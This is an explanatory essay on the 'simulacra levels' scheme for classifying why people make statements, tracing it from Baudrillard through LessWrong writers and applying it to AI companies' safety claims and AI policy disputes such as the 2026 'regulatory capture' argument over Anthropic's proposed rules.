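# Simulacra levels as a way to read statements about AI safety and policy

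## What are the four simulacra levels, and where did they come from?

"There's a lion across the river" looks like a report about an animal, but people can have at least four different reasons for uttering it, and simulacra levels are a scheme for telling those reasons apart. A commenter called Strawperson wrote out the four readings in spring 2020 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, underneath Ben Hoffman's post *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (2020). Lightly reworded, they run:

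- Level 1: There is a lion across the river.
- Level 2: I don't want to cross the river, or I don't want you to.
- Level 3: I'm with the popular kids, and we are too cool to cross.
- Level 4: Opposing "trans-river expansionism" went down well with a focus group of undecided voters.

Hoffman, who also writes as Benquo, put together an early version of the scheme in 2019 with his correspondent Jessica Taylor, borrowing from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz developed it from 2020 on, mostly to make sense of the Covid-19 pandemic, and people have since applied it to what AI companies say about safety. Nearly all writing about it is in blog and forum posts. Nobody appears to have tested it by experiment, so readers can judge it only by the arguments.

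### The levels one by one

At level 1, a speaker says something because it seems true and worth knowing, though the speaker can be wrong. Someone who mistakes a large dog for a lion and shouts a warning is still at level 1, and will take the warning back after getting a better look.

At level 2 a speaker says something, true or false, because believing it will make the listener act as the speaker wants. Newcomers tend to equate this with lying, which Mowshowitz calls the key misunderstanding of the level in *Simulacra Levels Summary* (2023). Suppose there really is a lion on the far bank of the river, and a villager announces it because she wants the berries there for herself. She is at level 2 because she would have said the same if there were no lion. On Mowshowitz's account level 2 speakers use mostly true statements, presumably because these hold up when checked. The motive can also be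 kind, as when a parent invents a lion to keep children out of a dangerous current. The scheme's founders contributed to the confusion with lying. Taylor glossed the second stage as "lies", Hoffman labelled level 2 "lying", and Mowshowitz's summary uses "Lies" in its short definition, well before his warning against that reading.

At level 3, people say something to show which group they belong to or support. A teenager repeating the popular kids' line doesn't expect anyone to change their route because of it, unlike the villager at level 2, who needs her neighbours to believe there is a lion. The facts still matter somewhat, because the line has to stay plausible. Mowshowitz argues that if someone shows it is obvious nonsense, the group and everyone who repeated it lose face.

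At level 4 that pull is gone, and the speaker says whatever feels advantageous or fitting, playing on associations without regard for the facts. Strawperson contrasted this with level 3, where people want their side to win: "at level 4, what matters is that you're on the winning side." Strawperson's example was an imaginary Soviet functionary who is a communist in the 1980s, a liberal democrat in the 1990s and a conservative nationalist by the 2010s. This functionary is calculating, and Mowshowitz first described level 4 in the same way, as saying what it is advantageous to say. In 2023 he changed the wording to what "feels like the thing for me to say here". He thinks people who live mostly at level 4 seldom scheme and have largely lost the ability to do so. He also sums up the level as "What GPT-4 would say", referring to OpenAI's language model. Readers have argued over whether the schemer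 and the person acting on instinct belong at the same level.

LessWrong's *Simulacrum Levels* page suggests testing a statement's level by asking what would make the speaker say the opposite. A speaker at level 1 would do so after seeing that the bank was empty. The berry-picker would reverse herself if she needed company on the other side, and the teenager would if the popular kids took up swimming. The candidate would need new polling, or just a sense that the old line no longer felt right for the audience.

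A reader who could follow the first three levels asked for an example of level 4, and Hoffman answered with a startup's business plan. At level 1, founders write a plan to find out whether the business is worth starting. At level 2, they publicise a plan they don't expect to follow, so that powerful incumbents won't notice what they are really building and crush it. At level 3, they write a plan to feel like a real business, and afterwards feel obliged to explain every decision as part of it. At level 4, they write a plan because venture capitalists want one, and nobody involved thinks anybody else cares whether it is even possible.

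### From Baudrillard to job titles

The numbering comes from Baudrillard's 1981 book *Simulacres et Simulation*. A simulacrum is an image or copy, and he was interested in copies that no longer have an original. He wrote about the signs of a whole culture and hardly at all about the motives of individual speakers. The English extract, *Simulacra and Simulations* (Baudrillard, 1988), lists four "successive phases of the image". An image first reflects a basic reality, then masks and perverts it, then masks the absence of such a reality, and finally bears no relation to any reality.

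Masking an absence is the hard idea here, and Baudrillard illustrates it best with the iconoclasts, who smashed holy images. He argues that they could have accepted icons if they had thought the images merely distorted God, but they feared that the icons had nothing behind them. For him, the decisive turning point is the move from hiding something to hiding that there is nothing. In *Unifying the Simulacra Definitions* (2020), Mowshowitz passes on more everyday examples from Michael Vassar, another participant in these discussions. An honest court reflects justice, a corrupt judge distorts it, a Soviet show trial conceals the absence of real courts, and a trial by combat does without the concept of justice.

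Hoffman and Taylor came to Baudrillard through a discussion of job titles. On 10 April 2019 Hoffman published *Excerpts from a larger discussion about simulacra*, part of an email exchange about what happens to language when employers give impressive titles to bad jobs. Taylor had pointed out that such titles don't become meaningless immediately. If half the people in bad jobs have good titles, a good title still predicts who will get hired elsewhere. The situation reminded her of Baudrillard's book, which she said she hadn't read, and she pasted in Wikipedia's summary of the four stages. She then proposed a mechanism in which words get their meaning by matching reality, but lies outcompete truths unless a social system protects itself. The lies still matter as game pieces after everyone has stopped expecting them to match anything, and eventually people treat them only as game pieces and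 no longer even as lies.

Hoffman applied this to job titles by imagining four worlds. In world 1, a company needs supervisors, promotes people who seem capable, and gives them a title so that everyone can keep track of who does what. As a side effect, the title lets another employer infer that somebody with money at stake chose this person, and that the person has since learned something about managing. Strangers also use titles to sort each other socially.

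In world 2, companies hand out managerial titles as a perk, for those side effects. Outsiders can now infer less from a title about who supervises whom. Titles may track the side effects better than before, since the best titles go to the people most skilled at getting them. Hoffman mentions the common advice that an early hire at a startup should negotiate over job title, because if the title is grand enough, the company will find it awkward not to make that person a major executive once it grows. Titles still bring real money and power, so someone who keeps track of the title and the job separately can benefit from the difference.

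By world 3 the trick no longer works. An interviewer who meets a "Vice President of Sorting" asks what the candidate actually did, or calls around to find out. The title still lets the employee feel like a member of the managerial class, and it probably impresses their parents. In world 4 almost everyone senses that the titles refer to nothing, but nothing real is left to compare them with, and a person who tells a good enough story about themselves can get others to go along with it. Hoffman's examples are Donald Trump, who played a great businessman on television and then ran for president as one, and Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos.

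Taylor's reply corrects the naive assumption that everybody lives in the same world and knows which one it is. In practice, some people are much savvier than others, and they exploit the labour of those who still think they are in world 1. Versions of the idea that assume people know which world they are in tend to lose this correction. Hoffman had already made part of Taylor's point when he wrote that world 3 always arrives unevenly, so that early on the savviest people know which titles to avoid. He had also compared the sequence to the stages of a speculative bubble.

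Over about a year, the explanation of the levels shifted from job titles, which illustrate a system decaying, to the lion sentence, which illustrates one speaker's purpose. On 5 March 2020, Hoffman's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* retold the sequence as a story about a band of foragers. At first they tell each other where the food is. Then one of them reports a lion at a spot where he knows there is food, to keep it for himself. Later "there's food over there" becomes a call to move in that direction, and anyone who just wants to check for food looks naive or disloyal. In the end, every assertion is a way to compete for position. Strawperson's comment reduced this to one sentence with four meanings, and a blogger who signs as Elizabeth called the comment the most helpful thing she had found for explaining the levels.

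Mowshowitz's first post on the subject, on 3 May 2020, was a response to Elizabeth. On 15 June he replaced the lion example with "There's a pandemic headed our way from China". At level 1 the sentence means what it appears to mean. At level 2 it means "act as if there might be one", and the speaker hopes listeners will hear it as level 1. The speaker may want to close the borders, or to sell masks at a markup. People also denied the pandemic at level 2, for instance to stop the public from hoarding masks. At level 3 the speaker wants to side with the people saying it, and at level 4 it is simply a good thing to be saying. He published two more posts, on 3 August and 7 September, and the summary on 30 January 2023.

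### Mixed motives and dominant levels

Mowshowitz holds that every statement has some effect on all four levels at once, whatever the speaker intended, and that people misunderstand each other when they attend to different levels. In a village where the lion sentence has long been the cool kids' slogan, someone who has just seen a lion will struggle to warn her neighbours. She means the sentence at level 1, they hear it at level 3, and any new wording she tries may become the next slogan.

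Mowshowitz drew up a cast of characters to describe people who attend to more than one level. For example, a health official might believe that a pandemic is coming and that saying so will set off a run on masks that hospitals need. The Oracle, who cares only about level 1, announces the pandemic. The Trickster, who cares only about level 2, says there is nothing to worry about. The Sage says only true things that don't have bad consequences, and keeps quiet because the warning would do harm and the denial would be false. People who know they are dealing with a Sage can infer from the silence that the official either doesn't know or thinks the answer would do harm.

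The Pragmatist weighs truth against consequences, along with whatever levels 3 and 4 add, whereas the Sage rejects any statement that is false or would have bad consequences. A Pragmatist will accept some bad consequences to tell the truth, but will lie once they get bad enough. Most people are probably somewhere between the Sage and the Pragmatist.

The Lawyer combines levels 1 and 3, saying the true things that make the best case for a side. If the official's party favours early lockdowns, the Lawyer accurately quotes the alarming case counts and leaves out the reassuring ones. The Politician works at levels 3 and 4 and never considers whether there is a virus. People take on these roles in particular situations, and few stay in one all the time. *A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) describes someone who is kind and human with their family but at level 4 about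 anything that touches on politics.

Mowshowitz also applies the levels to organisations and whole societies. A group's level is its dominant one, meaning the motive its members assume by default when somebody speaks. In a group at level 2, people hear any claim as a sales pitch and can hardly make sense of the idea that someone might say a thing just because it is true. In a group at level 3, people no longer hear a claim as being about the world. He thinks every large group contains activity at all the levels and needs some at level 1 to keep going.

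Mowshowitz puts level 0 below the other levels. It means acting with no thought of what the act communicates. A man who sees the lion and stays on his own side of the river, telling no one, is at level 0, even if others notice and draw their own conclusions. If he stays partly because of how it will look, he is sending a message and is no longer at level 0. Mowshowitz calls the person at level 0 the Hermit, and remarks that the only way to avoid the manipulation of symbols entirely is to have no symbols, which seems a lot to give up.

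### The claim that the levels rise

Mowshowitz makes a much bolder claim about groups. He says they drift to higher levels when they face no serious physical danger, because each level tends to beat the one before. He supports this with an argument about incentives, but doesn't count cases or measure any society's level at two dates.

His August 2020 post and the later summary each give parts of the argument. While listeners take words at face value, speakers can gain an advantage by saying things to shape what those listeners believe. As more speakers do this, listeners grow wary and start to ask what each speaker is after. Once everyone assumes an ulterior motive, saying something false is no great offence, and people can use claims to show which group they belong to. False claims show this better, since a person who repeats a true one might merely believe it. A member caught knowing that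 the group's slogan is false gets into more trouble than one who never checked, so people stop checking. But level 3 still depends on an audience naive enough to take claims seriously, and everyone keeps up appearances for that audience. When the audience shrinks, or when people openly admit that facts don't matter, talking nonsense is no longer embarrassing, and the group is at level 4.

By then hardly anyone is checking whether there is a lion across the river. Conditions get worse, and Mowshowitz hopes the consequences eventually become severe enough to force attention back to the facts. In a comment on Hoffman's 2020 post, Jay Molstad supplied "There's a lion right here" as the missing line for this stage.

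The step from level 1 to level 2 is the most convincing. It has a close parallel in biology, where harmless butterflies evolve the warning colours of poisonous ones and so gain protection from predators. But mimicry works only while the mimics are fairly rare, because predators that keep finding edible butterflies stop avoiding the colours. This suggests a lasting mixture of honest and dishonest signals at least as much as a steady climb through the levels. Hoffman argued in 2019 that the process must be cyclical on some scale, or there would be no level 1 left, but a stable mixture would also preserve some level 1.

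The exemption for physical danger makes the claim hard to refute, since one can always say that a society that stayed honest must have been in enough danger. Mowshowitz names one other force that holds the levels down, the market, which Baudrillard blamed for raising them. A firm that has to supply what its customers want can't lose touch with reality for long.

Trinley Goldenberg, another commenter on Hoffman's post, suggested a version that would be easier to check. Individuals who play at higher levels tend to beat others in their group, but groups whose members deal with each other at low levels tend to beat other groups. If that is right, there is no general upward trend to explain. A firm with close competitors should stay nearer to level 1 than a protected monopoly, and a monopoly that suddenly faces a rival should either move to a lower level or fail.

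## Do the different definitions describe the same thing?

The job titles illustrate a decaying system, while the lion sentence illustrates one speaker's purpose, so it isn't obvious that both describe the same four levels. Chris Leong, a LessWrong user, suspected that people were using the term in more than one sense and opened a thread called *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?* (Leong, 2020). Another user, Raemon, replied that people were conflating how a shared concept decays over time with how people treat facts as opposed to social life. Mowshowitz agreed that these ideas looked distinct but thought they fitted together, and in August 2020 he published his attempt to show how.

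### Mowshowitz's case for a match

Mowshowitz separates two definitions. The lion definition classifies a statement by why someone made it. The symbolic definition, his later name for Baudrillard's four stages, classifies a sign by how it relates to reality. He reads the symbolic definition as mainly describing whole systems. Once the members of a group expect one level's motives by default, the group's signs come to have the matching relation to reality.

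A person at level 1 wants to pass on the truth, so the words can reflect reality. At level 2 the speaker wants to steer people and presents a distorted picture as the real one. At level 3, in his phrase, "one pretends to pretend". The teenager repeating the popular kids' slogan isn't seriously trying to fool anyone about lions, but still acts like someone making a claim about them. The claim has to be close enough to reality for listeners to recognise it, but not so close that they mistake it for a report. At level 4 the speaker stops pretending, and the only consequences that matter are those for other symbols.

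Mowshowitz therefore claims that level 3 is "at war with knowledge". People at that level get into trouble if they fail to use the group's symbols, as someone who cares about actual lions might when there is no lion across the river. They also get into trouble if they are caught knowing that the slogan is false. Mowshowitz quotes the Watergate question about what the President knew and when he knew it. Leaders in such a group prefer hints to explicit orders, because giving an order leaves them with both knowledge and responsibility, and because a follower who needs one is a poor follower. This hostility to knowledge ends at level 4, because nobody there expects statements to be based on knowledge.

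The account of deniability is persuasive even without Baudrillard's theory. But it depends on an outsider who would punish the lie, which is why Mowshowitz thinks level 3 is unstable.

### Where the match breaks down

In Vassar's court example, the fair court and the corrupt judge fit levels 1 and 2 on either definition, since a judge can sell a verdict only because people still expect courts to deliver justice. In a Soviet show trial, the robes and confessions hide the absence of a real court, which is level 3 on one definition. On the other, the level depends on the participants' motives, which can differ. A prosecutor may want the public to believe in a conspiracy and act accordingly, which is level 2, while a witness may denounce a colleague to prove his loyalty, which is level 3.

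Trial by ordeal is the example that fits worst. Vassar puts it at level 4 because it "lacks and denies the concept of justice". But judged by motive it belongs at level 1, because people who used ordeals generally believed that God would reveal who was guilty, and they were trying to find out the truth.

Even at level 2, the match between the definitions is less secure than Mowshowitz suggests when he calls it relatively uncontroversial. In one of his short versions of the symbolic definition, symbols at level 2 "inaccurately describe reality." But the villager who wants the berries reports a real lion, and Mowshowitz thinks most level 2 speech is true. He could reply that the symbolic definition applies to the system, not to her one remark. The match then becomes a prediction that a group full of manipulators will end up with unreliable signs, which is plausible but could be wrong. In a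 market where buyers check everything, for example, all the labels could be accurate even if every seller is at level 2.

Baudrillard (1988) distinguishes feigning an illness from simulating one. Someone who feigns an illness goes to bed and claims to be ill, while someone who simulates an illness produces some of the symptoms. Feigning only hides the difference between sick and well, but simulation threatens that difference because a doctor will find real symptoms. If both people only want a day off work, the lion definition puts them both at level 2 because it goes by motive, even though the difference between them is very important to Baudrillard.

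The definitions differ most clearly at level 3. Leong's thread illustrates the stages with public prayer. At first, people pray because they believe. Then some pretend to believe to gain status. By the third stage, nearly everyone is pretending, but they still have to be careful because a few naive believers would punish an obvious fake. In the fourth, prayer is a social move with its own rules. Swearing during a prayer breaks them, but nobody minds if a churchgoer posts drunken photographs the next day.

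Leong later worked out that people at level 3 in the prayer story pretend that a community of true believers still exists, whereas in Mowshowitz's version they actually identify with the group and present this as if it were a belief about the world. Raemon had a similar doubt about the job titles, since "Vice President of Sorting" shows little about anyone's allegiances. Mowshowitz answered that he meant level 3 more broadly, to include showing which things or groups one wants to raise or lower in status. Raemon still saw a mismatch, because by that stage the grand titles are starting to lose status.

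In his 2023 *Simulacra Levels Summary*, Mowshowitz concedes that the symbolic definition misses what is essential about level 3, its focus on association and coalitions, and that the lion definition misleads people about level 4. He still thinks all the definitions describe parts of one concept. But it was doubtful from the start whether they agree about levels 3 and 4, and their agreement about levels 1 and 2 is weak evidence of a shared concept, because almost any account of honesty and deception would include those levels.

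He also calls the levels "a useful fake framework", meaning roughly a model that people use while knowing it isn't strictly true. That is a fair defence of keeping several definitions, but it doesn't justify assigning a level by one definition and then drawing conclusions from another. For example, hospital staff who repeat the hospital's slogan about patient safety out of loyalty are at level 3 by motive, but the hospital may still be very safe.

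### The two-by-two table

Hoffman had suggested a different arrangement in March 2020, in the same post as the story about the foragers. He thought the straight line from level 1 to level 4 had some merit but hid a resemblance between levels 1 and 3, and another between levels 2 and 4. People at level 1 unselfconsciously use descriptions of the world to understand it. People at level 3 use relationships and social identities in the same way, and are disoriented when an important one turns out to be invalid. People at level 2 treat descriptions as something to manipulate, and people at level 4 treat relationships in the same way.

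On this view, level 3 need not be a corruption. For example, people use much body language to stay in rhythm with each other, and it never described the world. Hoffman's example of a corrupt level 3 is medicine. Everyone justifies physicians' privileges by their expertise in healing, but nobody can acquire those privileges just by showing that they can heal people.

In Leong's thread, Daniel Kokotajlo turned the same pattern into a table. He called one row "naive deontological", which here means following a simple rule about what to say, and the other "consequentialist", which here means choosing words for their effects.

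| | Truth | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Level 1: say it if you think it is true | Level 3: say it if you identify with the team that goes with it |
| Strategic | Level 2: say it if you want the listener to think you believe it | Level 4: say it if you want the listener to think you identify with that team |

The table classifies cases that the lion definition leaves ambiguous. A teenager who likes the popular kids and repeats what they say is at level 3. A teenager who finds them tedious but repeats what they say to get invited to their party is at level 4.

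The table also leaves out a good deal. Kokotajlo saw an obvious tendency for level 1 to turn into level 2, and level 3 into level 4, but was less sure about the step from level 2 to level 3. The table doesn't require that step, so it doesn't imply a long historical decline. It also doesn't imply that level 4 speakers have lost the ability to plan. If anything, they need to plan rather well. Raemon found the table much crisper than Mowshowitz's version and likely to be useful in more situations, but didn't think it should be called "simulacra", because it no longer has much to do with copies replacing originals.

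### Can anyone plan at level 4?

Mowshowitz accepts the comparison behind the table, that level 4 is to level 3 as level 2 is to level 1, but considers it incomplete. It leaves out what he calls the alien nature of level 4, its opposition to logic and its indifference to physical reality. In the August post he argues, roughly, that people lose what they don't use. People who operate at level 4 have no use there for logic or physical cause and effect, so they discard both and can improve things in the real world only through others at the levels in between. He offers no evidence that people lose this ability, and a politician who spends all day on associations may still be able to reason about practical matters, such as planning a kitchen extension.

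*A Crisper Explanation of Simulacrum Levels* describes a mechanism behind the levels. People carry models of the physical world in their heads, and a person's public image is other people's model of that person, so it is a model of a model. A model of the image would not add another layer, because how people perceive an appearance is just the appearance again. Societies move up the levels as they stop caring about the lower layers. At level 2 they care more about what people believe than about the world, and at level 3 they care more about what people seem to believe. Level 4 begins when everyone knows that no one is left to convince.

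At level 4, nobody listens to statements for information, and speakers can use them only as moves in a conflict. A story has to hold up only until the current conflict ends. This would explain why people at this level contradict themselves without shame and don't plan far ahead, and why there is no level 5.

A commenter objected that plausibility still limits what people can say. The writer Ibram X. Kendi and Donald Trump can take very different positions, the commenter argued, and either would lose supporters by shifting too far. If so, audiences are still reading statements for information about the speaker. Ruthenis also gave an imaginary level 4 motive for publishing the explanation itself, and it looks a lot like planning. In it, the author expects to meet someone worth dominating tomorrow, thinks that person may read LessWrong, and wants the topic to be fresh in their mind.

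Readers of the 2023 summary found another problem. Mowshowitz's character the Lizard operates only at level 4 and "does that which creates or captures power", but Mowshowitz also says that treating level 4 as having motivations is a mistake. One reader proposed that people at level 4 have motives but can't reason about how their actions serve them. Mowshowitz's revised wording, that people mostly say what feels right, allows another answer. He describes them as carrying out old adaptations, and a habit that once won people power can persist in someone who isn't seeking it, just as people who don't want to gain weight can still like sugar.

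That removes the contradiction, but it makes level 4 harder to tell from level 3, where people also repeat things by instinct. Another reader asked why Mowshowitz puts people who can still plan at the same level as those who can't, and how he knows that most people at that level can't. The same reader suggested defining level 3 as describing social reality, level 4 as trying to change it, and level 5 as "just vibing".

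Mowshowitz accepts that some people can operate at level 4 and still think clearly. A commenter on the August post gave Steve Jobs, Walt Disney and Elon Musk as examples of leaders who use symbols to reshape reality but can also think about plain facts. On this reading, Musk budgets carefully but sets deadlines to motivate people, not as predictions. Mowshowitz replied that the three are "pretty special" and that others who try it may lose their grip on reality. His claim is therefore about how often people at level 4 lose the ability to plan. It seems cleaner to define level 4 by the table and treat that loss as a separate claim, which might be true of only some people.

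### What became of Baudrillard

A commenter on the August post who had been reading Baudrillard said that LessWrong was building an elaborate scheme on a misinterpretation, and that the people who started it had read only a Wikipedia summary. The commenter argued that LessWrong readers treat level 1 as an ideal from which people have fallen, whereas Baudrillard thinks that level 1 has vanished and level 2 is disappearing. The commenter added that Baudrillard hated *The Matrix* because its characters can escape from the simulation.

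Nobody disputed the part about Wikipedia. A participant in Leong's thread had already noted the irony that no one there had read Baudrillard, and Mowshowitz said he felt rightly shamed and had ordered the book. He was still reading it when he published his unification.

On level 1, Baudrillard's text mostly supports the commenter. Baudrillard opens with a Borges story about an empire whose mapmakers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. He first reverses the story, saying that today the map comes first and the territory is rotting away. He then rejects this version too, because the difference between map and territory has disappeared. He argues that Disneyland is presented as imaginary so that visitors will believe the rest of America is real, when the rest of America is the same kind of place as Disneyland.

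Rosa (2008), in *A Misreading Gone Too Far?*, sets out an earlier list of Baudrillard's, from 1976, with three historical orders. Counterfeiting dominates from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, production in the industrial era, and simulation today. None of these is an honest stage. But Rosa also thinks the theory leaves room for a golden age before the simulacra, when reality could still be real, so LessWrong's story of a decline from honesty has some basis in the theory. Violaris, in *One More Spiral in the Simulacrum*, argues that Baudrillard keeps relying on the distinction between reality and representation while he announces its end. Kellner (2007), in *Notes to Jean Baudrillard*, records that Baudrillard distanced himself from the film in a 2003 interview.

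The complaint is strongest at level 3. In *The Third Order of Simulacra*, Shapiro connects the masking of an absence with consumer society after the Second World War, including its media and shopping malls. This has little to do with showing loyalty to a group, which is what level 3 means in the lion definition.

Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that he keeps Baudrillard's four-part definition and rejects nearly everything else. He finds Baudrillard's hostility to money, trade and mass production nonsensical. He grants only that something can get lost when people exchange what they make for symbolic rewards, and recommends Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* on that point.

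This is a reasonable way to use a book, and the scheme could hardly follow Baudrillard all the way, because Levels 1 and 2 are useful only if there is a fact about the lion apart from what people say about it. Another commenter, who was hungry and had a sore back, couldn't see how anyone could be living in a world without ground truth. But Mowshowitz also says that a careful reading of Baudrillard confirms that the two definitions describe the same thing, so it matters whether he has read Baudrillard correctly.

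### Bullshit and professed belief

A commenter on the same post thought any attempt to unify accounts of dishonesty should include the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. A liar misrepresents the facts or what he believes about them. Frankfurt's bullshitter may do neither, but always misrepresents "what he is up to". Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made. In the commenter's mapping, people tell the truth at level 1 and lie at level 2. At level 3 they bullshit about physical facts but may lie or tell the truth about social ones, and at level 4 they always bullshit.

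The border probably belongs one level lower, between levels 1 and 2. Mowshowitz separates those levels by whether the speaker cares if the statement is true. The berry-picking villager would have announced a lion whether or not there was one, and she hides her interest in the berries, so she already fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter. The levels add to his account by sorting bullshitters according to whether they aim to change what the listener does, show loyalty, or follow the mood. They also cover a case that his account doesn't. In a group wholly at level 4, everyone knows that statements are moves in a game, so speakers are no longer hiding what they are doing.

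LessWrong also had older phrases for professed belief. "Belief as attire" refers to beliefs that people profess to show which group they belong to, and "belief in belief" to thinking that one ought to believe something without believing it. Level 3 adds little to these phrases, but Level 4 adds the possibility that the loyalty to the group is also fake. For example, the beliefs of Strawperson's Soviet functionary are attire in every decade, but calling them that doesn't settle whether he was ever loyal to any of the groups he joined.

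## What do the levels reveal about AI companies' statements and AI policy disputes?

Suppose an AI company announces, "This model is safe to release." LessWrong's test is to ask what would make the company say the opposite, and the answer is different at each level.

| Level | What the company means | What would change the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We tested the model and don't expect it to do serious harm | Worse test results |
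| 2 | Buy it, and don't regulate us | An audience that wants to hear something else |
| 3 | We are one of the responsible labs | Allies starting to say that no such model is safe |
| 4 | "Safe" sounds right at the moment | A change of mood, with no news about the model |

If the company cancels the launch because its testers got the model to plan a cyberattack, that is evidence for level 1. If its sales staff call the model harmless while its executives tell generals how dangerous it is, that is evidence for level 2. At level 3, the company would stop calling the model safe when friendly labs signed a letter demanding outside review, even though its own test results hadn't changed. At level 4, the company might replace "safe" with "patriotic" in its press releases after an election.

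Levels 1 and 2 are the hardest to tell apart. An honest company will withdraw a claim after bad results, but a company that only wants sales will do the same if customers are likely to discover them. The two would act differently if nobody outside would ever learn of the bad results, but outsiders can't observe that case. Comparing what a company tells different audiences can also mislead, because whether a model is safe depends on who is using it and for what. A company can honestly tell a bank one thing and a school another.

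### Mowshowitz's own cases

Mowshowitz brings up the levels in conversations about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 podcast interview mostly about AI, they came up as an idea he thinks more people should have heard of. But when he analyzes a particular statement about AI policy, he tends to use ordinary words such as "vibes" and "shibboleth". The levels fit what he wrote in each of the cases below, but he doesn't name them.

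In 2023 he tried to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had both published what he considered bizarrely poor arguments about the dangers of AI. He thinks both are highly intelligent and mean well. He theorized that they believe public debate can't handle nuance and can only turn a single "Dial of Progress" up or down. On this view, any talk of AI's dangers turns the dial down, even a sound argument for a narrow rule. Someone who believes this should shout "Yay Progress" by whatever means work, and checking whether each argument is true misses its purpose.

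That would put Cowen and Andreessen mainly at level 2, choosing arguments for their effect on policy, and partly at level 3, cheering for a side. Mowshowitz has evidence about Cowen. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting some people with Covid under controlled conditions and isolating them. Cowen compared this to the weak Dutch lockdown. When Hanson protested that he had proposed no such thing, Cowen answered that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". So Cowen did hold roughly the theory of communication that Mowshowitz attributes to him, though he was discussing a different subject three years earlier. Mowshowitz quotes nothing comparable from Andreessen, and both men may simply have believed their arguments.

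This diagnosis implies that if the two were leaving out nuance only because the public can't handle it, they should be willing to discuss the risks frankly in private. Mowshowitz proposed a trade on that basis. People worried about AI would campaign harder for progress in housing and energy. In return, believers in the dial would put their effort there too, and would decline to discuss extinction in public instead of making unsound arguments. One commenter thought the dial was mostly imaginary, since societies have slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping other technology.

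Mowshowitz took a very different approach in March 2025, when OpenAI published an account of how it thinks about safety. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* treats the document as an argument and mostly praises it, even though a company that sells AI has good reason to describe it as a tool that people will always control. Mowshowitz disputes three assumptions: that AI will remain a "mere tool", that savings and property will go on protecting people much as they do now, and that progress will come without sudden jumps. He disputes the first by arguing that competition will push people to hand decisions over to AI, and that they will remove humans from the process once humans no longer add anything. OpenAI could answer that argument with evidence or a plan, but it could say little to a critic who had already decided that the document was marketing.

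The disagreement about sudden jumps is over what to learn from GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI now thinks it is safer to release each model, learn from how people use it, and apply that to the next one. Mowshowitz agrees for now, provided the company also uses the releases to find out when to stop.

One remark in his reply does look like a level 3 diagnosis. OpenAI defined misuse partly as violating "democratic values", and he calls the phrase a shibboleth, a word people use to show which group they belong to. He uses the diagnosis to find a vague phrase, then immediately returns to the object level by asking whether it means whatever most people dislike or whatever changes opinions in a direction that experts disapprove of.

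Later in 2025, he was much harsher about David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast. The administration's budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and the news site Semafor had reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was lobbying against it. On the podcast, the hosts accused Anthropic of using warnings about AI to raise money, and accused it and its allies of advocating a pause in AI development.

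Mowshowitz gives three explanations for this. One is that the hosts are sincerely confused, because they don't expect AI to become smarter than people, often use "existential" risk to mean job losses, and call anyone with any worry about technology a "doomer". He also reads the episode as a threat meant to make Anthropic back off. Finally, he thinks some of it was lying. He was "very confident" that the people who said Anthropic wanted a pause knew this was false, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written at length about the need to beat China, and a pause would have badly damaged the company.

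If the hosts were confused, they were at level 1 and wrong, while the other two explanations put them at level 2. The argument for lying is the weakest of the three. Mowshowitz's evidence shows that the claim was false, but the confusion he describes could explain why the hosts believed it. He says the transcript mostly didn't show who was speaking, so he wrote "they" throughout, which makes it hard to say what any one person knew. His offer to talk to the hosts in public or in private was better than his diagnosis, because it would help if they were confused and do little harm if they weren't.

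Mowshowitz's language comes closest to levels 3 and 4 in *AI #179 Part 2*, a post from the summer of 2026 about an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed early, and OpenAI and Google followed. Mowshowitz writes that the later signers "want to be on the right side of the vibes, and also the money". He compares companies under pressure to sign to a greengrocer who recites the correct shibboleths every week so that people will leave him alone. The image apparently comes from Václav Havel, who described a shopkeeper in communist Czechoslovakia displaying a party slogan he didn't care about.

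Mowshowitz's best evidence is that these companies gave up nothing by signing. But he also attributes an ordinary commercial motive to Nvidia, which sells chips and gains when the models that run on them are cheap. That motive explains Huang's signature without treating it as symbolic.

### The "regulatory capture" dispute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlines a law on the most advanced AI. Its five principles are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that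 big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Strictly, regulatory capture means that an industry has come to control the agency that regulates it. The columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, shares Sacks's complaint but rejects the term, arguing that big business created these rules and has no need to capture them. Sacks uses the term to claim both that the rules would hurt small firms more than large ones and that Amodei wants them for that reason.

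Whether small firms would suffer depends on whom the law covers. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about an earlier draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

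A rough calculation suggests he had a point. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 can manage in training, would take around seven million hours to do 10²⁵. At $2 an hour to rent the chip, that comes to about $14 million. The manifesto *ninety five theses on ai* argues instead that safety tests are no real barrier to entry for a company spending $100 million or more on a training run. That is plausible, but a well-funded startup could cross Anthropic's threshold for much less, and would find it easier each year as computing gets cheaper. The burden would depend on what else the law required and on whether anyone raised the threshold over time.

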